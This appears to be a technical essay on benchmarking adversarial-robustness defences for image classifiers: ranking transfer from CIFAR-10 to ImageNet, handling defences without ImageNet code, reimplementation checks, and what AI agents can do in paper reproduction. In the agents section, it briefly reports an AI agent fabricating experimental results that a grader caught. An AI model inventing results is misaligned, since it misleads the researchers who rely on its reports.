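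The ResNet-50 from the Robustness library scores 29.22%, while the one from Salman and colleagues scores 34.96%. Both models use ordinary adversarial training, and the two teams overlap, so the 5.7-point gap must come mostly from differences in the training recipe. If one of the models had included a new defensive idea, readers would probably have credited that idea for the gap.

Extra training data also confounds the comparison. According to RobustBench, the WRN-70-16 that Gowal and colleagues trained in 2020 reaches 65.87% on CIFAR-10 with extra images and 57.14% without them. The leaderboards flag extra data for this reason. The Model Zoo's tables list the network but not the training data, so anyone who chooses ImageNet models from them has to look up the data. Preprocessing also varies between ImageNet models.

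An ImageNet comparison of released models can therefore show that one model, such as a Swin-L, withstands AutoAttack at 4/255 on more of the test images than another, such as a ResNet-50. That is the right comparison for someone who wants to download a robust classifier. But it can't show that masked pretraining, for example, is the best defence at scale, because researchers ran the rival methods on other networks with other recipes, or didn't run them at all. A method's absence from the comparison also doesn't suggest that it fails on ImageNet.

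Comparisons within one paper are stronger evidence about a method. For example, Xie and colleagues measured a 3.2-point gain by comparing the same network with and without their noise-removing layers. The benchmark by Dong and colleagues includes only the version with the layers, and no other defence in it uses a ResNet-152. That version was the most robust ImageNet model in the benchmark, but we can't tell from the benchmark how much of its lead came from the PGD training, the layers or the larger network.

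### Do CIFAR-10 rankings hold on ImageNet?

The missing ImageNet models would matter less if CIFAR-10 rankings carried over to ImageNet. Seven papers appear on both RobustBench lists, which allows a rough test. The table gives the best model from each paper, in order of CIFAR-10 score, using figures from Croce and colleagues' Model Zoo.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
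| MeanSparse, an addition to trained models | 73.10% (WRN-94-16) | 58.92% (Swin-L) |
| Design rules for convolutional networks | 71.07% (RaWRN-70-16) | 48.94% (RaWRN-101-2) |
| MixedNUTS, a mixture of two networks | 69.71% (ResNet-152 and WRN-70-16) | 58.50% (ConvNeXtV2-L and Swin-L) |
| Data filtering | 58.09% (WRN-34-20) | 40.60% (WRN-50-2) |
| XCiT recipe | 57.58% (XCiT-L12) | 47.60% (XCiT-L12) |
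| Robustness library | 49.25% (ResNet-50) | 29.22% (ResNet-50) |
| Fast training | 43.21% (PreActResNet-18) | 26.24% (ResNet-50) |

Seven methods form 21 pairs, and 19 of them are in the same order on both datasets. Much of this agreement comes from the two oldest models, which rank last on both datasets and account for 11 of the 19 pairs. Among the other five methods, two of the ten pairs change order.

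Two pairs of defences swap order between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with larger gaps on ImageNet. MixedNUTS trails the design rules by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 but leads by 9.6 on ImageNet, where it combines two large modern networks. The XCiT recipe trails data filtering by half a point on CIFAR-10 but leads by seven on ImageNet. Since the networks differ in both cases, the reversals may be due more to architecture than to the methods.

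MeanSparse's first place is also less impressive than it looks. Its CIFAR-10 model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but only 73.10% under a stronger attack. The model it was built on scores 73.71%, so the addition no longer appears to help. That base model has no ImageNet counterpart in the Model Zoo.

A cleaner test is possible between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have images of the same size and the same usual budget. Nine methods have a WRN-34-10 without extra data on both leaderboards, leaving aside LBGAT, which has several versions on CIFAR-100. These are their scores and ranks according to RobustBench:

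| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Training for large perturbation bounds | 58.04% (1st) | 30.35% (6th) |
| Efficient augmentation | 57.81% (2nd) | 31.85% (2nd) |
| Data filtering | 57.30% (3rd) | 31.13% (3rd) |
| Decoupled Kullback–Leibler loss | 57.09% (4th) | 31.91% (1st) |
| Low-temperature distillation | 56.94% (5th) | 30.59% (5th) |
| LAS-AT, which learns its attack settings | 56.26% (6th) | 30.77% (4th) |
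| Adversarial weight perturbation | 56.17% (7th) | 28.86% (7th) |
| Backward smoothing | 51.12% (8th) | 26.94% (8th) |
| Progressive hardening | 50.72% (9th) | 24.57% (9th) |

The bottom three defences keep their ranks. Among the top six, 8 of the 15 pairs change order, about as many as a random shuffle would produce. Those six are within 1.8 points of each other on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 on CIFAR-100, so chance and small differences in tuning could explain many of the changes.

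Large gaps between methods therefore seem to persist when the dataset changes, at least between the two CIFAR datasets, while small ones often don't. Moving to ImageNet is a much bigger change, because the image size, the budget, the network and the training schedule all differ, so a CIFAR-10 lead of a point or two is very weak evidence about which method would do better there. Of the nine methods in the table, only data filtering has a model on the ImageNet list.

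## What can be done when a defence has no ImageNet code?

Most defences tested on CIFAR-10 have no ImageNet model, so anyone planning an ImageNet benchmark has four options for handling them.

| Option | Cost | Main risk | What the researchers can claim afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the defence out and say so | Almost nothing | The missing defence may be the best one | A ranking of the defences that have ImageNet models |
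| Ask the authors | An email and a few weeks' wait | No reply, or no ImageNet model to send | If a checkpoint arrives, a score for the authors' own model |
| Test on a smaller dataset | Up to about a tenth of an ImageNet run per model | The order may change on the full dataset | A ranking on the smaller dataset |
| Rebuild the code | Programming, plus days or weeks of computing | Bugs and poor settings | A score for a reimplementation |

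Leaving a defence out doesn't make the other scores wrong, but readers may mistake the best of the few defences tested for the best overall. Researchers can reduce that risk by listing every defence they considered, with its CIFAR-10 score and the reason for leaving it out. The reasons should be specific, because a reader can follow up on "the code did not run" or "the authors did not reply" but can do little about "nobody has trained this on ImageNet".

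### Asking the authors

Emailing to ask for the code takes so little effort that it makes sense to try it first. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) studied thirteen defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* and obtained the source code for all of them, either from a public repository or by asking.

Thirteen out of thirteen is less conclusive than it sounds. If a share p of all defences had obtainable code, a random sample of thirteen would all have it with probability

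$$p^{13}$$

which is still 5% when p is 0.79. The sample wasn't random either. Tramèr and colleagues chose papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, each illustrating a different idea. Their count also covers code of any kind, so it gives no indication of how many authors could have supplied an ImageNet model.

It helps to ask a defence's authors for specific things. The most useful is an ImageNet checkpoint, even an unpublished one. The next most useful are the settings and logs of any ImageNet runs they tried, including abandoned ones, because those show which settings to avoid. Authors who never used ImageNet may still know which settings they would change first. It also helps to set a deadline, since SABRE's authors took more than six weeks to release one fix, and to publish the answers so that the next team needn't ask again.

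Authors who know their defence will be benchmarked have a reason to send the best model they can make, perhaps one tuned long after the paper appeared. The benchmark should therefore report the checkpoint's date and any changes from the published method.

Tramèr and colleagues also wrote to the teams behind all thirteen defences before submitting their paper, offering to share attack code or adversarial examples. All but one team acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not answer. Many researchers who reply when told that their defence has failed would probably also check a reimplementation of it.

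Testing a defence on CIFAR-10 first, against an attack designed for it, can save computing time. If the defence fails, there is little reason to spend weeks training it on ImageNet. Tramèr and colleagues substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen defences they attacked, and most turned out to add no robustness. Designing these attacks takes expert time, though, because no single strategy worked on all thirteen.

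### Testing on a smaller dataset

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, examined whether a model trained against one kind of attack also resists others, such as artificial fog or snow. They adversarially trained 48 models and judged that full ImageNet would take too much compute, so they used ImageNet-100, a subset containing every tenth class. They trained ResNet-50 networks for 90 epochs on machines with eight V100 processors, mostly against ten-step attacks. Because the subset has about a tenth of the images, training all 48 models took about as much compute as training five would have taken on the full dataset.

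Other substitutes keep different features of ImageNet. The last column of this table is the number of training images multiplied by the number of pixels in each.

| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Image size | Pixels per epoch, relative to CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 50,000 | 32 × 32 | 1 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 100,000 | 64 × 64 | 8 |
| Full ImageNet, shrunk | 1,000 | 1.28 million | 64 × 64 | About 100 |
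| ImageNet-100 | 100 | About 128,000 | 224 × 224 | About 125 |
| Full ImageNet | 1,000 | 1.28 million | 224 × 224 | About 1,250 |

ImageNet-100 has the same image size as ImageNet, so researchers can use the same crops, perturbation budget and early network layers, and nearly all the code they write will still work on the full dataset. A defence that needs too much memory for large images will also fail on ImageNet-100, a problem that testing on CIFAR-100 would not reveal.

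ImageNet-100 drops 900 of ImageNet's classes, which makes the task easier. An attacker who will accept any wrong answer has 99 to choose from instead of 999, and fewer of them are close to the right one. For example, Kang and colleagues took every tenth class from a list that groups ImageNet's well over 100 dog breeds together, so only about a dozen breeds remain. Robust accuracy will therefore usually be higher on ImageNet-100 than on ImageNet, and the two figures belong in separate columns. Papers also need to list their classes, because another team could pick a different hundred.

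The loss of data may matter more for the ranking. Kang and colleagues tested an undefended ResNet-50, trained on all of ImageNet, on only the hundred classes. They ignored its other 900 outputs, and it classified 94.2% of unaltered images correctly. An undefended ResNet-50 trained only on the subset scored 86.7%. The training recipes may have differed, but most of the 7.5-point gap probably comes from the first network's larger training set. The gap could be wider for adversarial training, which overfits more easily. Comparing a released ImageNet model with a rebuilt defence trained on the subset would therefore be unfair, so every method in the comparison has to train on the same hundred classes.

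Settings that work on ImageNet-100 may also fail on the full dataset. With batches of 256 images, 90 epochs come to about 45,000 weight updates on ImageNet-100 and 450,000 on ImageNet. A method that overfits on the subset might not overfit with ten times the data, so the best weight decay and stopping point could both change.

Runs that need less compute make it practical to test such settings. With ViT-S and two-step attacks, the nine-run search described earlier would take less than two days instead of 17 on eight processors. Kang and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.0001 throughout, a value that later lowered robust accuracy by almost six points in Pang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments. A few extra runs could have shown whether it was also too low for ImageNet-100.

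Researchers can check how well a subset predicts ImageNet results by using it to train methods whose ranking on the full dataset is already known. The reversal between ViT-S and ConvNeXt-T that Singh and colleagues found would make a demanding test. A subset that doesn't reproduce it is a poor guide to differences of a few points.

### Rebuilding the defence

When a defence's authors have no model to share, the defence can be included in the full ImageNet comparison only if someone reimplements it. But reimplementation is the option most likely to misrepresent the defence, as DEEPSEC did with PGD training. The procedure below catches many errors before the compute-heavy runs begin.

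1. **List every setting and its origin.** Mark each value as coming from the paper, the authors' code, an email or a guess. The guesses are the first settings to tune.
2. **Compare one training step.** If CIFAR-10 code exists, give both versions the same weights, images and random starting perturbation. After one update, the losses, perturbations and new weights should agree except for rounding.
3. **Match the CIFAR-10 results.** Train the rebuilt version with the authors' settings and run the attack from their paper, with the tolerance for retrained models given earlier. Train plain PGD in the same code too, and check that the defence's advantage over it is as large as the paper reports.
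4. **Test the ImageNet code on a known method.** Leave the defence out and reproduce a published model, such as the 50-epoch ConvNeXt-T of Singh and colleagues, which reached 46.5%. If the score is too low, the fault lies in the data loading, the attack or the training recipe, and the defence has nothing to do with it.
5. **Scale up in stages.** Add the defence, train on a subset and then on the full dataset. Change only what ImageNet requires and record each change.
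6. **Tune within a stated budget.** Give plain adversarial training the same budget. Report the ranges searched, the number of runs, the processor-hours, any failed runs and the images used to choose the final model.
7. **Invite the authors to check.** Send them the code, logs and scores before publication, allow a few weeks, and print any objection that remains.
8. **Label the result.** Every table should call the model a reimplementation and name the people who wrote it.

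The plain PGD runs in the third and sixth steps matter because many defences include adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues found that several methods advertised as improving adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. Without a baseline from the same code, a rebuilt defence could be credited with robustness that comes entirely from PGD training.

*AutoAdvExBench* has a good example of a label. It warns that some of its defences may be simplified or have poor hyperparameters, and that breaking its version of a defence does not prove that the original is broken.

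A high score for a rebuilt defence deserves more confidence than a low one. If the model does well against strong attacks and beats an equally tuned baseline, the method can evidently work on ImageNet, even if better settings would improve it further. A low score shows only that this code failed with the settings tried. A benchmark can therefore report a good result with the usual caution about attack strength, but it should describe a poor one as inconclusive unless the defence's authors agree with it or a second team reproduces it.

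### What AI agents make cheaper

AI agents, which are language models that can edit files and run commands, can now do much of the programming. Their reliability depends on what they start from, and they are best at getting existing code to run.

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) measures this ability with 270 tasks based on 90 scientific papers. In the hardest version, an agent receives a paper's code, installs the libraries, runs the code and answers questions about the output. On the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.78% using the coding tool Claude Code, or 95.5% after people corrected grading errors by hand. The whole test cost $87, about $2 for each of its 45 tasks. The same model had scored no more than 42.22% with the benchmark team's own tools. The team declared the benchmark solved in December 2025.

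An agent could probably now repair much of the outdated defence code that *AutoAdvExBench* could not get to run, for a few dollars per defence. The success rate might be lower than on CORE-Bench, which uses only code that somebody has already got to work, because its tasks need known answers. The repaired code would need the same checks as a port.

Writing code from a paper alone is harder. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked AI agents to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch and graded them on 8,316 small requirements written with the papers' authors. The best agent scored 21.0%, less than people with machine-learning PhDs achieved on part of the test.

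Scores have since risen, mostly on an easier version of the test. *ReproAgent* (2026) reports 73.7% on PaperBench Code-Dev, compared with 19.8% for a basic agent, but the basic agent's figure comes from the original PaperBench report, which used an older model. According to *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025), Code-Dev grades the code without running it or checking results. A robust-training program with the wrong batch-normalisation mode or stopping rule could therefore lose very few marks.

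Agents score much lower when their code is checked more strictly. *SA-Bench* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) broke 30 recent papers into 1,491 specific implementation claims and checked whether agents' code followed them. The best combination of model and tools averaged 0.301 out of 1. Agents attempted most of the requirements but often implemented them wrongly, in code that could still run. They did best on numbers stated in the paper, such as hyperparameters, and worst on experimental protocol, which includes datasets, baselines and metrics. A language model graded the code and agreed with human checkers about 87% of the time. *SA-Bench* didn't test the strongest models of 2026, so current agents may do better.

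Agents can still fail to reproduce a paper's results when they have its original repository. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) tested agents on 150 reproduction tasks from 15 PaperBench papers. Their success rate was 57.4% with the paper and its repository, and 64.4% with a research package designed for agents. On one paper, the agent with the repository had so much trouble with the software environment that it completed only three training attempts, while the agent with the package trained 17 models. On another, the agent with the package made up results, which the grader noticed.

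*PAPERBENCHX* (2026), the most recent broad test, asked agents to reproduce a key experiment from each of 93 papers, mainly in other sciences such as photonics and chemistry. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra earned 59.08% of the available credit on average but fully reproduced only 13 experiments. Agents often built and ran much of an experiment correctly, then failed to show that the results supported the paper's claim.

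*PAPERBENCHX* also has a useful safeguard against invented results. The graders delete everything the agent's program has produced, rerun the program in a clean environment and score only the new output. Repeating a whole ImageNet run would double the compute required. A benchmark could instead rerun the attack on the saved model, then repeat a short stretch of training from a saved checkpoint and compare the losses with the original log.

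### What agents cannot supply cheaply

Agents don't reduce the computation that adversarial training needs, and the common tests of paper reproduction largely avoid the problem. For its December 2025 system card for GPT-5.2-Codex, for example, OpenAI used only the ten PaperBench papers that each need less than 10 GB of external data. ImageNet's training images take up more than 100 GB, so a paper that needs them would not qualify.

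The other obstacle is settings that a paper never states. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, built an agent that tries to recover them by studying the code of related papers, running and correcting its own program, and looking for practices shared by many implementations. On 40 papers about subjects such as recommendation systems and time series, its results still differed from those of the official code by 10.04% on average. That is much larger than the gaps between leading defences, although the measures are not the same.

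Copying common practice would be risky for adversarial training, because the most common weight decay in the survey by Pang and colleagues made TRADES and PGD training less robust. Using a program's results to correct it is also harder on ImageNet. The agent built by Li and colleagues compares its scores with those in the paper, but a defence that nobody has run on ImageNet has no published ImageNet score to compare with.

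The missing settings then have to come from the authors or from a search. Suppose three settings are unknown and each has three plausible values, which gives 27 combinations. At the earlier estimate of 360 processor-hours for one two-step run of ViT-S, trying them all would take 9,720 processor-hours, or about seven weeks on eight processors. At an assumed price of $2 per processor-hour, the search would cost about $19,000 for a single defence. An agent could write the code, start the runs and detect failures, but the training would cost almost the same.
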